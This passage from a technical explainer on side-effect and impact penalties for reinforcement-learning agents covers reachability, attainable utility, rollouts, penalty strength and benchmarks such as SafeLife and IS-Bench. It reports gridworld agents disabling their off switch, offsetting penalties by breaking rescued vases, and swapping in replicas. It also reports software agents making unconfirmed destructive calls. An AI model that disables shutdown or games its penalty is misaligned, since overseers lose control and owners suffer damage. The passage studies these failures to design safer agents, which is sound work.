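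With $\gamma_r$ at 0.99, an open door gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and a broken vase gives 1 − 0 = 1.

**Relative reachability** is the average loss of access to all states, not only to the baseline:

$$d(s, b) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b, x) - \text{reach}(s, x),\ 0\big)$$

Without discounting, the robot can reach all four states from the baseline but only two once the vase is broken, so the distance is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

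**Attainable utility**, the measure that Turner and colleagues use, replaces the states with n reward functions. $V_r(s)$ stands for the most that the agent could still earn from state s under function r:

$$d(s, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r |V_r(b) - V_r(s)|$$

Suppose one function gives one point for an intact vase and another gives one point for an open door. Breaking the vase removes the first point, but it is still possible to earn the second, so the distance without discounting is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

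| Distance from the initial state | Door open | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Features, with weights 1 and 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| Attainable utility, undiscounted | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attainable utility, $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

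### Reversible and reversed

An open door is reversible, because the robot could shut it. On route A the robot does shut it, so the change is also reversed. A feature distance depends on whether the door is shut now. Undiscounted reachability depends on whether the robot could still shut it. Under a difference penalty with λ at 1 and no discounting in the return, the three routes come out as follows:

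| Distance | Route A: door opened, then closed | Route B: door left open | Route C: vase broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, $\gamma_r$ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.096 | 1 |

With undiscounted unreachability, the distance never falls if the baseline is fixed and nothing happens by chance, so no penalty is ever cancelled later. If the robot can't get back to the baseline from state s, it can't get back from any state it reaches afterwards, since a way back from there would also be a way back from s. The distance is therefore 0 until the robot can no longer get back, and 1 from then on. The robot can empty every drawer onto the floor and leave the mess for its owner without any penalty, as long as it would be able to put everything away again.

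A discount inside the reachability measure adds a penalty for the time the reversal would take. If the robot needs N steps to shut the door, the distance is $1 - \gamma_r^N$. At the end of route B, the robot is nine steps from the door and needs a tenth step to close it, so with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the distance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. The distance grows a little with each step away from the open door and shrinks with each step back, so the robot recovers part of the earlier penalty by walking towards the door.

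The penalty may be too small to change what the robot does. With λ at 1, walking past the door at step 10 instead of stopping to close it saves the robot a step worth 0.1 and adds a penalty of 0.096, so the robot leaves the door open. Lowering $\gamma_r$ to 0.9 raises the distance to 0.65, and the robot closes the door. But a door 44 steps away would then count as 0.99, almost the same as a broken vase. The designer has only $\gamma_r$ to set both how promptly the robot should tidy up and how much worse permanent damage is.

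Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted reachability ignores lost reward, so a state one step away counts as close even when that step incurs a large loss. If the robot could replace the vase in one step by spending the owner's savings, the broken vase would be at distance 0.01. They suggest adding a term for such losses.

### What the Vase world shows about discounting

The discount also explains most of the offsetting in the Vase world, where agents with the inaction baseline rescued a vase and then put it back to break. An agent holding a whole vase is several steps from any state with a broken one. Discounted unreachability and relative reachability count those steps as distance, which the agent can remove by breaking the vase. Without the discount, the steps add no distance, and the agents left the vase alone.

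In one exception, undiscounted relative reachability still led to offsetting when Krakovna and colleagues replaced the maximum in its formula with an absolute difference, which counts gains as well as losses. An agent that has saved the vase can reach states that it couldn't reach if the vase were broken, and the absolute difference counts that gain as a deviation.

But counting only losses can lead an agent to disable its off switch. In another small world, the switch would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under both relative reachability and attainable utility when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too. Disabling the switch counts as a gain because the agent can do more if it stays on. Krakovna and colleagues add that penalizing gains can also hinder improvements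 that people want.

The robot closes the door only if an open door adds to the distance. But a reachability measure that penalizes an open door, because closing it takes time, also penalizes a rescued vase, because breaking it takes time. A feature distance can penalize a broken vase and not a rescued one, but only if the designer decides in advance which of the two is damage.

### The size of the damage

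Another weakness of unreachability is that its value is 1 after any irreversible change, however large. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in the Box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments. The Box world is based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

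Pushing the box to the right is also strictly irreversible. The agent can return the box to its old square, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact initial state. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths, and the agent gains by taking the shorter one.

The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 per move. On a scale where 1 means the safe path and 0 means the box in the corner, an agent without a penalty scored 0. An agent with the unreachability penalty also scored 0, whichever baseline Krakovna and colleagues used. Agents with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 for every baseline, because pushing the box into the corner puts far more states out of reach than the safe path does.

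Krakovna and colleagues (2020) compare breaking an egg with setting the kitchen on fire. A reward for being able to return to the initial state falls by the same amount in both cases, so an agent that has to break an egg for its task loses no more of this reward if it also sets the kitchen on fire. The same could happen on the robot's errand. If the owner unwraps the delivered parcel, the initial state is out of reach, and the robot loses no more reward by breaking the vase as well.

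Relative reachability does grow with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a house has several vases, each of which can break independently. Every broken vase halves the number of states that the robot can still reach, so without discounting the distance after k breakages is

$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

Under relative reachability, breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the tenth adds less than 0.001. This gives a robot that has already broken a few vases little reason to be careful with the rest. Attainable utility avoids this if the designer includes one reward function for each vase, because each breakage then lowers the attainable reward for exactly one function, always by the same amount. The designer can also weight the states in relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this because people value access to some states much more than to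 others.

The computation also grows quickly, because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. A house with 20 objects that can each be in two positions has about a million states and a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form isn't practical beyond small grid worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states instead.

Even in their grid worlds, the agent had to learn which changes it could reverse. It began by treating every state as unreachable from every other, and updated these values as it moved around. A change therefore counted as permanent until the agent had found a way to undo it. For example, an agent that had never shut a door would receive the full penalty for opening one.

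### Restorations that only look complete

If the distance records only whether a whole vase stands on the table, the robot can take route C, break the vase and put a replica in its place. It loses 5 when the vase breaks and gets 5 back when the replica is in place. With two extra steps to fetch the replica, its return is 8.3, compared with 8.0 on route A, so it breaks the vase whatever the value of λ. The owner may not mind if the vase came from a supermarket, but if their grandmother made it, the robot gets the 5 back even though the replica doesn't make up for the loss.

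A stricter distance would distinguish the replica from the original vase, but an agent can almost never restore the exact state of a large environment. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also define a version of reachability that gives partial credit. A final state that differs from the target by an amount δ counts as $e^{-\delta}$ instead of 0. If the replica has a δ of 0.1, it counts as 0.905 and leaves a distance of 0.095. Someone still has to choose δ, which is the same decision as choosing the weights in a feature distance.

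The robot can also restore every object and still change what somebody knows or believes. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title term for changes the task didn't call for in what people or other agents know or believe. Their examples include false beliefs, such as expecting a cake that somebody has already eaten, and ignorance, as when a robot moves things and people don't know where. A true belief can also do harm, for example by spoiling a surprise party.

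They tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves. A person who can't see into closed cupboards then comes in, expecting to find everything in its old place. A robot trained only on its task put everything into one cupboard to save time. A person looking for the dishes then lost 7 extra points, and a person who would check only one cupboard never finished. With the remedy, the robot lost 4 points by putting everything back where it came from. In another test, the robot took the quickest path and knocked over a wet-floor sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. With the remedy, the robot lost 2 points by walking round the sign.

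A difference penalty on the positions of objects could produce the same behaviour in these tests if the weights were large enough. The person arrives after the robot has left, so putting the dishes back is enough to make the person's beliefs true again. Restoring the objects is not enough when someone is watching. If the owner comes past while the front door is open, concludes that there has been a burglary and goes to call the police, the robot can then shut the door and get its point back, but the owner still believes there was a burglary.

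Klassen and colleagues deal with this by giving the robot a final reward that depends on both the last state and what the person has seen, so two identical kitchens can have different values. A designer could define a distance in the same way by including each person's observations in the state. The penalties would cancel as before, but people don't forget what they have seen when the robot puts things back, so undoing a change would rarely remove the whole penalty.

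Measuring such a distance is much harder than checking a door. Klassen and colleagues note that beliefs are largely unobservable, and in their experiments they wrote the person's possible policies by hand. Their reward also counts a belief only by its effect on how well the person does afterwards, so a false belief that leads to no loss does not reduce the robot's reward.

### A bucket of water

Armstrong (2019) asks in *Reversible changes* whether a designer could settle these questions without knowing what people care about. A robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water at its edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest way across is to kick the bucket into the pool.

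If only the quantity of water matters, the robot can undo this by refilling the bucket. If the balance of salts matters, because somebody prepared the water for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of difficult work. If the exact molecules matter, because somebody's late husband took his last bath in this water, nothing can undo it. The bucket and the pool are physically the same in all three cases, so if the distance is computed from physical facts alone, refilling the bucket reduces the robot's penalty by the same amount in each.

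Turner replied that the robot should walk round the bucket, and that attainable utility isn't about literal reversibility. Kicking the bucket would disturb most of the reward functions, and leaving it alone carries no real risk. Armstrong answered that sometimes the robot has to kick it. Nearly every action is irreversible under some conceivable reward function, so an agent that avoided all such actions could do almost nothing.

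His objection applies to one of his own earlier proposals. Armstrong and Levinstein had suggested taking a wide range of utility functions and measuring the AI's largest effect on any of them. A single function that values the molecules in the bucket is then enough to keep the robot away from it, and similar functions exist for every other object. Averaging the effects instead can make the penalty for an important change too small. If one function in a thousand gives a point for keeping the husband's bath water, kicking the bucket adds only 0.001 to the distance.

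Another reader, Michael Cohen, argued that attainable utility might get most cases right without any information about human preferences. For most reward functions, a bucket with the same balance of salts is as good as the old one, so the loss is roughly the cost of making the mixture again. An expensive mixture would then get more protection than a cheap one. This is a good answer for the industrial water, though Cohen was unsure that the method works so neatly. It doesn't help with the bath water, which has no use that would appear in a random set of reward functions.

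### Putting values into the distance

Krakovna concluded that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of what people value (AXRP podcast, 2021). In her reply to Armstrong, she described two ways a designer can account for values. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, the designer can lower λ so that the bucket matters less than the goal. If the water itself is precious, the designer can give more weight to the states or reward functions that involve it.

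She thought this acceptable as long as the measure needs less information about people than a full account of their values would. Armstrong agreed, arguing that a designer needs some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact.

But choosing weights makes the designer redo some of the work that the penalty was meant to save, because the weights bring back part of the list of possible damage. Mistakes in the weights also affect how much of the penalty is removed when the robot undoes a change. If the weight on the vase's identity is too low, replacing the vase with a replica can count as repairing it. Too high a weight on the exact contents of every bucket makes the penalty for ordinary work too large for the robot to do it.

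Krakovna suggested inferring preferences from the initial state. That would work for a vase someone has put on a high shelf, but a bucket of bath water by the pool looks like any other bucket. Asking people is more reliable, though it takes their time, and members of the same household may give different answers.

### Effects of software tools

A software agent changes things by calling tools, which are functions that send an email, move a meeting or place an order. Designers may find it easier to define a distance for such an agent, because whoever wrote each tool can describe what it does. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office and shop, and described each tool with one of four labels and a list of the records it reads and writes.

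| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | computes an answer without touching any record | working out the date of next Friday |
| Read | looks at records without changing them | listing emails |
| Write | makes a change that the agent can correct later | moving a meeting |
| Destructive | makes a change that nobody can take back | sending an email, deleting an event, paying |

Kovalenko and Redchych label a tool by its consequences, not by what it does to the database. They call sending an email destructive because the recipients have read it, even though sending only adds a message to a mailbox. Suppose a designer measured distance by the mailbox's contents. An agent that sent an email by mistake and then deleted its own copy would be penalized 1 for sending and credited 1 for deleting, although the email would still be in the recipient's inbox.

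They used the labels to train and test models, not to compute an impact penalty, but the labels could supply the missing part of a distance. For example, a designer could use

$$D = (\text{records that differ from the baseline}) + m \cdot (\text{destructive calls so far})$$

where m is the charge for one destructive call. The second count never falls, so the agent keeps paying for the email even after it has tidied the mailbox. The charges still cancel, provided that the state includes the count.

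The labels would need adjusting first. In the simulated office, creating an event is labeled a write, but deleting one is labeled destructive. An agent that created an event by mistake and then deleted it would restore the calendar and still incur the penalty m, much as a comparison with a no-op penalizes the robot for closing the door. The designer could exempt records that the agent created, but only if nobody had seen them before the deletion.

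The training results also suggest keeping the labels in the reward or the surrounding software, instead of relying on what the model has learned. Before training, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 office tasks. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it made none. In the shop, whose tools weren't in the training examples, the untrained model made 7 such calls in 547 tasks, and two trained versions made 24 and 37. Kovalenko and Redchych then wrote the labels into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names during training. That brought the 24 down to 19, which wasn't a significant improvement. The models had mostly learned to ask before using particular tools, and much less before doing something irreversible.

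A penalty computed from the labels would avoid relying on what the model had learned about a tool's name, but the labels would have to be right. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive. The standard treats these marks as advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found the marks widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

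## Harm before the undoing and after the measurement

Even when the distance has the right features and weights, a difference penalty adds up to just the distance at the end of the episode. Harm that ends before then or begins afterward adds nothing to the total.

### While the change lasts

Suppose the robot has to put down a trolley for ten steps during its errand. It can leave the trolley across a fire exit, which counts as distance 2, or in an alcove, where it bothers nobody and counts as 0. Using the alcove takes three extra steps, which lowers the return by 0.3. Without discounting, the robot loses 2λ when it blocks the exit and gets 2λ back when it moves the trolley away, so it blocks the exit whatever the value of λ. The total penalty would still be zero if the robot blocked the exit for ten thousand steps before clearing it.

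A total penalty of zero is right when a change matters only if it is still there at the end. Scaffolding round a house is ugly and blocks the light, but the owner accepts it because it will come down. The same goes for a door that the robot opens on a mild day and closes on its way back. Zero is wrong for a fire exit that the robot blocks and later clears, because the exit has to work at every moment and clearing it doesn't help anyone who needed it earlier.

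The penalty can still discourage blocking the exit indirectly, if the distance includes injuries. Suppose a fire starts with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, somebody gets hurt if the exit is blocked, and an injury counts as distance 1,000. Ten blocked steps then add 10 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 1 to the expected final distance, and with λ = 1 the robot uses the alcove. But the robot would see a fire in only about one in a thousand such episodes, and in none if the designer's simulator has no fires. The penalty therefore misses temporary harm when the harm leaves nothing behind that the distance measures, or when it is too rare to occur in training.

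*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a trace that a final check misses. A robot has to put an apple on a plate that turns out to be stained. The final state looks the same whether the robot wipes the plate before or after putting the apple on it. A distance that recorded what the apple had touched would distinguish the two cases, but few designers would think to record that.

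The benchmark has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 safety risks, and it checks some conditions before a risky step and others after it. The robot should wipe the plate before the step and turn off the stove afterward, and a difference penalty would reward it for turning off the stove. With only a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o met 81.5% of the "after" conditions that came up but only 16.7% of the "before" ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 90.5% and 30.3%. When the prompt listed the conditions, both models met more than 94% of the "before" ones, so their earlier failures came mostly from not noticing the risk. These models are from 2025 or earlier and nobody had trained them with an impact penalty, so the percentages are weak evidence about newer agents. The gap is still a bad sign for a penalty on final distance, which gives no direct incentive for the precautions that these models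 missed most.

### When the undoing fails

The zero total also assumes that the agent succeeds in undoing the change. Suppose a robot finds a vase in its way. It can lift the vase aside and put it back, with a 5% chance of dropping it, or walk around it, which takes five extra steps and reduces its reward by 0.5. A broken vase counts as a distance of 5, so lifting it adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 to the expected distance.

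| λ | Expected charge for lifting the vase | Cost of walking round | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | lifts the vase |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | lifts the vase |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | walks round |

Any λ above 0.1 stops the robot from taking the shortcut on which it certainly breaks the vase. With λ between 0.1 and 2, it still accepts a 5% chance of breaking the vase on each errand. If it runs the errand every day, it will more likely than not break the vase within two weeks, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 0.51. Setting λ above 2 stops the robot from taking that risk, but with the discount-matched difference and γ at 0.99, it also lets a robot that has broken the vase gain by stalling.

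The robot takes the risk because the penalty is risk-neutral. With λ at 1, the expected penalty is the same, 0.25, for a 5% chance of breaking the vase, a scuff of size 0.25 that is certain to happen, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of damage of size 25,000. A designer may want to treat these three cases very differently.

Squaring the distance raises the expected penalty for lifting the vase to 0.05 × 25 = 1.25, so the robot walks round it. Closed cycles still add no penalty. Large damage counts for more, but the penalty is still risk-neutral in squared distance. Another option is conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst share of runs. In the worst tenth of the runs in which the robot lifts the vase, half end with it broken, so the average distance is 2.5. An agent trained on that average walks round the vase at any λ above 0.2, and a change that it always manages to undo still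 adds no penalty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, recommends reporting tail risk instead of relying on average performance.

All of this depends on the agent learning the right probability of failure. If the simulated vase never slips, the robot learns that lifting it adds no penalty and will lift it at any λ.

For software agents, 5% may be optimistic. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write code to operate shopping, email and other apps. Sometimes a block of code fails after some of its actions have taken effect, and the agent rewrites the block and carries on. Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 such cases and compared the apps' databases before the failed block, after it, and at the end of the run. They could confirm the partial execution and judge the outcome in 143 cases, and 30 of those recoveries did harm. After weighting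 for how they drew the sample, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 repeated something the agent had already done, and four destroyed data that existed before the run, for example by emptying a shopping cart.

Recovering from an error and undoing a side effect both require an agent to work out what it has already changed, and these agents often got that wrong. The two tasks are still different, and Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the failed block caused all the harm.

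One result favours the difference penalty. Of the 51 recoveries that did harm across the whole sample, 49 left damage that lasted to the end of the run. A penalty on final distance would have covered nearly all of this damage, provided the distance included the right records.

### After the last step

Suppose the robot leaves a tap running at step 18 and the episode ends at step 20. The sink overflows ten steps later, causing a flood that would count as a distance of 20. The robot's penalty is zero because the distance covers water damage but not the position of taps, and there is no water damage yet when the episode ends. The designer could include taps in the distance, but would then have to include everything else that can lead to damage later.

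Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects with inaction rollouts, which are simulated continuations in which the agent does nothing from then on. The designer runs one from the present state and one from the baseline state, then compares them at the same later times. The comparison shows that the kitchen floods only in the rollout from the present state.

They needed this for the stepwise baseline. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline too. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later time, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. A comparison five steps ahead would miss the flood. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average over all later times. Applied to a distance, with $s^{(k)}$ for the state after k idle steps and $b^{(k)}$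 for the baseline at that time, the average is

$$\bar D(s) = (1-\gamma_f)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_f^k\, d(s^{(k)}, b^{(k)})$$

The weights add up to 1, so in a house where nothing moves by itself, $\bar D$ equals the ordinary distance. With $\gamma_f$ at 0.99, a flood that starts in ten steps and lasts counts as 20 × 0.99¹⁰ = 18.1. One that starts in 500 steps counts as only 0.13, so slow damage adds almost nothing to $\bar D$.

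If $\bar D$ replaces $D$ in the difference penalty, the terms still cancel, and the total without discounting is $\lambda\bar D(s_T)$. If the robot turns off the tap before the sink overflows, $\bar D$ falls back to zero and the robot's earlier penalty is fully cancelled. In the stepwise version, the earlier penalty remains.

Lindner and colleagues object to simulating an idle agent in the rollout. If an agent jumps, for example, the simulated agent can't prepare for the landing, so jumping looks dangerous. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead. The difference penalty makes this fault less serious, because the penalty for the jump is cancelled when the agent lands. The rollout from the last state determines the total penalty, and if the agent really switches off there, the assumption that it stays idle is correct.

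The main drawback is that rollouts need a model of the environment, and the method Krakovna and colleagues used to compute them also assumed that the environment was deterministic. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that nobody can compute rollouts accurately in the real world, because small uncertainties grow with every simulated step. They expect the worst errors with the inaction baseline, which requires simulating the world without the agent from the start. They did no experiments, and their objection is stronger for predicting the weather than for predicting how a sink fills.

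A rollout can also help when the user wants a temporary change. In *Implicit Intelligence*, a user asks an agent to reduce motion on the screen for video editing, and the calendar shows the session ending in two hours. The agent should turn the setting on and schedule it to turn off when the session ends. The setting is the same at the end of the agent's run whether or not the agent scheduled anything, but a comparison three hours ahead would show the difference. Ten models made no plan to switch back 64% of the time on requests with this kind of time limit.

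### What the remedies give up

The table compares the difference penalty with several additions, for λ = 1 and no discounting in the return.

| Penalty | Door open for ten steps, then closed | Fire exit blocked for ten steps, then cleared | Tap left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference penalty alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With a holding penalty of 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| With a limit of 1.5 on the distance | 0 | not allowed | 0 |
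| With inaction rollouts, $\gamma_f$ = 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Measured 30 steps after the end | 0 | 0 | 20 |

**A small holding penalty** lowers the return for temporary changes too. At 0.02 per step for each unit of distance, the robot loses 0.4 by blocking the exit and 0.3 by using the alcove, so it uses the alcove. The three original routes stay in the desired order, with returns of 7.8 for A, 6.6 for B and 2.4 for C. However, scaffolding of distance 2 that stays up for 100 steps now incurs a penalty of 4, almost as much as a broken vase. The designer can avoid this by applying the holding penalty only to things that people need all the time, such as exits.

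*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) goes further by penalizing harm at every step and never cancelling the penalty later. The penalty is β times the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for the individual than a reference action. In the paper's example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but harms half the patients each time. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the average harm rate, and any β above 0.5 makes medication the better second choice. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other treatment, so Li and colleagues have to assume how closely the two outcomes are correlated.

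**A hard limit on the distance** allows small temporary changes without penalty and forbids large ones. With a limit of 1.5, the robot can open a door but can't block the exit. It also can't open two doors at once, because the limit applies to the sum. If the limit has to hold with certainty, as in an example from *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot may not lift the vase at all. A limit on the average is much weaker because, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes, a policy can satisfy it while individual runs break it. For example, a cap of 0.3 on the average final distance would allow the 5% gamble.

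Raising λ can't replace such a limit. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can read λ as the multiplier on an implied constraint. Under the difference penalty, that constraint applies to the expected final distance, so even a very large λ doesn't limit the distance at earlier times.

*MDPO* (2026), which is about robot hands, shows how to turn a limit on the peak into a sum that an ordinary algorithm can handle. Let $M_t$ be the largest distance so far. The charge at each step is

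$$\max(D(s_{t+1}) - M_t,\ 0)$$

and without discounting these charges add up to the largest distance in the episode. This is itself a difference penalty, with the peak in place of the distance, and since the peak never falls, the robot never gets a refund. Routes A and B both have a peak of 1, so this charge alone gives the robot no reason to close the door. It also makes later disturbances free up to the old peak. A robot that has put up and taken down scaffolding of distance 2 could then block the exit without any further charge. *MDPO* combines the limit on the peak with one on the accumulated cost, and a designer of an impact penalty would likewise need to keep the charge on final distance.

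**Measuring later** requires no model. The designer lets the world run on after the robot stops, as the SafeLife tests do, and then computes the distance. A reversed change goes unpenalized only if it has no consequences before the measurement. The designer has to choose how long to wait, and a flood that starts after the measurement still goes unpenalized. A long delay also gives the owner time to turn off the tap, which removes the robot's penalty.

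### Readings taken during the run

Penalizing temporary harm requires measuring harm at every step. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) describes one way to do this for agents that operate a phone. A model that can process images takes each screen and the action taken there, infers the consequence, and labels the step as risky or not. It then evaluates the whole run from these step-level results, without using the final screen. It could therefore flag an agent that posted a private photo and deleted it a minute later, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss.

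A record of the steps can miss harm too. In an example from *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), an agent emails a user's requested slides to the group the user named. The log looks like routine internal email, so a judge that reads only the log finds no harm. But the group includes an outside address, which a second judge finds by querying the state of the system. Relying on the log is also risky because the agent writes part of it. The paper proposes counting a run as harmful if either judge finds harm.

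Trofimov and Novikov found a similar gap when they used a rule that searched the log for repeated calls. It caught 75% of the duplicated actions but only 41% of all harmful recoveries, because a first-time deletion or a wrong order doesn't repeat an earlier call. Their database snapshots covered the file, mail and payment apps only in part, and in 49 of the 200 cases they showed no trace of the change even though the agent's request had reached the server. A distance computed from those snapshots would have missed the same changes, both during the run and at its end.

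## Setting the strength of the penalty and testing the agent

After choosing a baseline and a distance, a designer must also choose λ. Each step of the robot's errand lowers its reward by 0.1, so with λ at 1, a unit of distance lowers the reward as much as ten steps do. The robot will then take up to ten extra steps to shut a door and up to fifty to avoid breaking the vase.

### Thresholds on the errand

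Without discounting, the robot undoes a change of size m if the refund exceeds the cost of the steps it needs. If the repair takes k extra steps and each step costs c, the condition is

$$\lambda m > kc$$

Suppose the robot has walked past the open door, and going back to shut it takes four extra steps. Shutting the door lowers the total penalty by λ, but the extra steps lower the reward by 0.4, so the robot goes back only if λ is above 0.4. The same comparison determines whether it avoids damage in the first place. Breaking the vase saves five steps, which raises the reward by 0.5, but adds 5λ to the penalty, so the robot avoids breaking it if λ is above 0.1.

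The upper limits on λ come from changes the task makes unavoidable. Route A ends at distance 0, so no value of λ makes it unattractive. But if the parcel's new position counts as a distance of 2, the errand is worth 8 − 2λ, while standing still for 20 steps is worth −2. If the episode ends on delivery, a robot with λ above 5 abandons the errand. If the robot can keep acting after delivery, it starts carrying the parcel back when λ reaches 0.5.

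| What the robot should do | Condition | Values of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the vase | 5λ > 0.5 | above 0.1 |
| Go back four steps to shut the door | λ > 0.4 | above 0.4 |
| Leave the parcel where it delivered it | 2λ < 1 | below 0.5 |
| Do the errand, if the episode ends on delivery | 8 − 2λ > −2 | below 5 |

Only values of λ between 0.4 and 0.5 meet all four conditions. If the door were six steps away, no value would. The designer could then raise the door's weight in the distance measure, because only the product of λ and each weight matters. With a feature distance, it is simplest to fix λ at 1 and write the weights in points of task reward. For this errand, the door needs a weight above 0.4, the vase above 0.5, and the parcel below 1.

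With the discount-matched difference and γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.85 by taking the shortcut and the penalty for breaking the vase is 4.30λ. The threshold λ above which the agent spares the vase therefore rises from 0.1 to about 0.2.

A designer can also avoid setting a penalty per unit of distance. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) learned a separate reward function for side effects and optimized it while keeping the agent close to the best policy for the task. On the errand, the designer might let the robot's task return fall up to half a point below its best, 8.5, and have it minimize the final distance within that allowance. Route A just qualifies, but with an allowance of 0.4, the robot would have to break the vase. The designer still has to choose how much task reward the robot can give up, but that may be easier to judge than λ.

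### Why training needs a gentler start

These thresholds apply to the best policy. An agent that is still learning can give up at a much lower λ, because it hasn't yet learned that undoing a side effect cancels the penalty.

Suppose that early in training, when the robot opens a door, it closes it again one time in ten and delivers the parcel one time in twenty. Opening the door then adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to its expected task reward and 0.9λ to its expected penalty. If λ is above about 0.56, the robot learns to leave the door shut, so it never practises closing it.

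The usual remedy is to start with a small λ and raise it during training. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, explain that an agent that faces a large penalty too soon has no time to adapt its policy, so it avoids the penalty by doing nothing. With a difference penalty, it is safest to raise λ only between episodes.

*ROSARL* (2023) measured a similar trade-off in a grid world that penalized the agent for stepping into lava. Small penalties produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. When the agent sometimes slipped, it needed a larger penalty to stay safe. Likewise, deterring the robot from taking a 5% risk of breaking the vase requires a higher λ than deterring it from breaking the vase for certain.

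### How SafeLife works

Wainwright and Eckersley tested a difference penalty at several strengths in SafeLife, where far more can go wrong than on the robot's errand. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent can move in four directions and add or remove a live cell next to it. It earns one point for each red cell it removes, three for each live cell it adds to a blue goal, and one for reaching the exit.

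Some boards contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random. Yellow patterns grow back after a disturbance, unlike the green ones. Wainwright and Eckersley tested each agent on 100 fixed 26-by-26-cell boards per task. On the building and removal tasks, the agent had to complete at least half of its task before it could leave.

To measure side effects, they let the board run on without the agent for 1,000 states after the episode and recorded how often each position held a green cell. They did the same with a copy of the board on which the agent had never acted, starting from the same time. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other. Moving a cell x squares takes tanh(x/5) units of work, so a shift of one square takes about 0.20 and a shift of ten takes about 0.96. Adding or removing a cell takes 1.

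The measure averages over 1,000 states to reduce the effect of randomness. An agent that disturbs nothing scores exactly 0 on a board without spawners, but with spawners, two runs of an undisturbed board still differ by about a tenth of the average number of random cells.

Training used a much simpler measure than the test, because an agent trained on the test measure could learn the test without learning to be careful. It was the plain difference penalty, with the initial state as baseline and the number of changed cells as distance. The count leaves out the agent's own cell and its goals. The paper's main text could also be read as describing a holding penalty, but a footnote confirms that the agent gets the penalty back when it resets a cell. The Partnership on AI, where Wainwright and Eckersley worked, conceded that this penalty is an easy way to measure side effects but not a good one.

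### What the SafeLife penalty did

On boards without spawners, the penalty reduced damage but made the agents somewhat worse at the task. The table gives the share of the possible task points the agents earned, the average number of steps, and the damage to green cells as a share of the largest possible damage.

| λ | Building: task | Building: steps | Building: damage | Removing: task | Removing: steps | Removing: damage |
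|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 569 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 87 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 566 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 |

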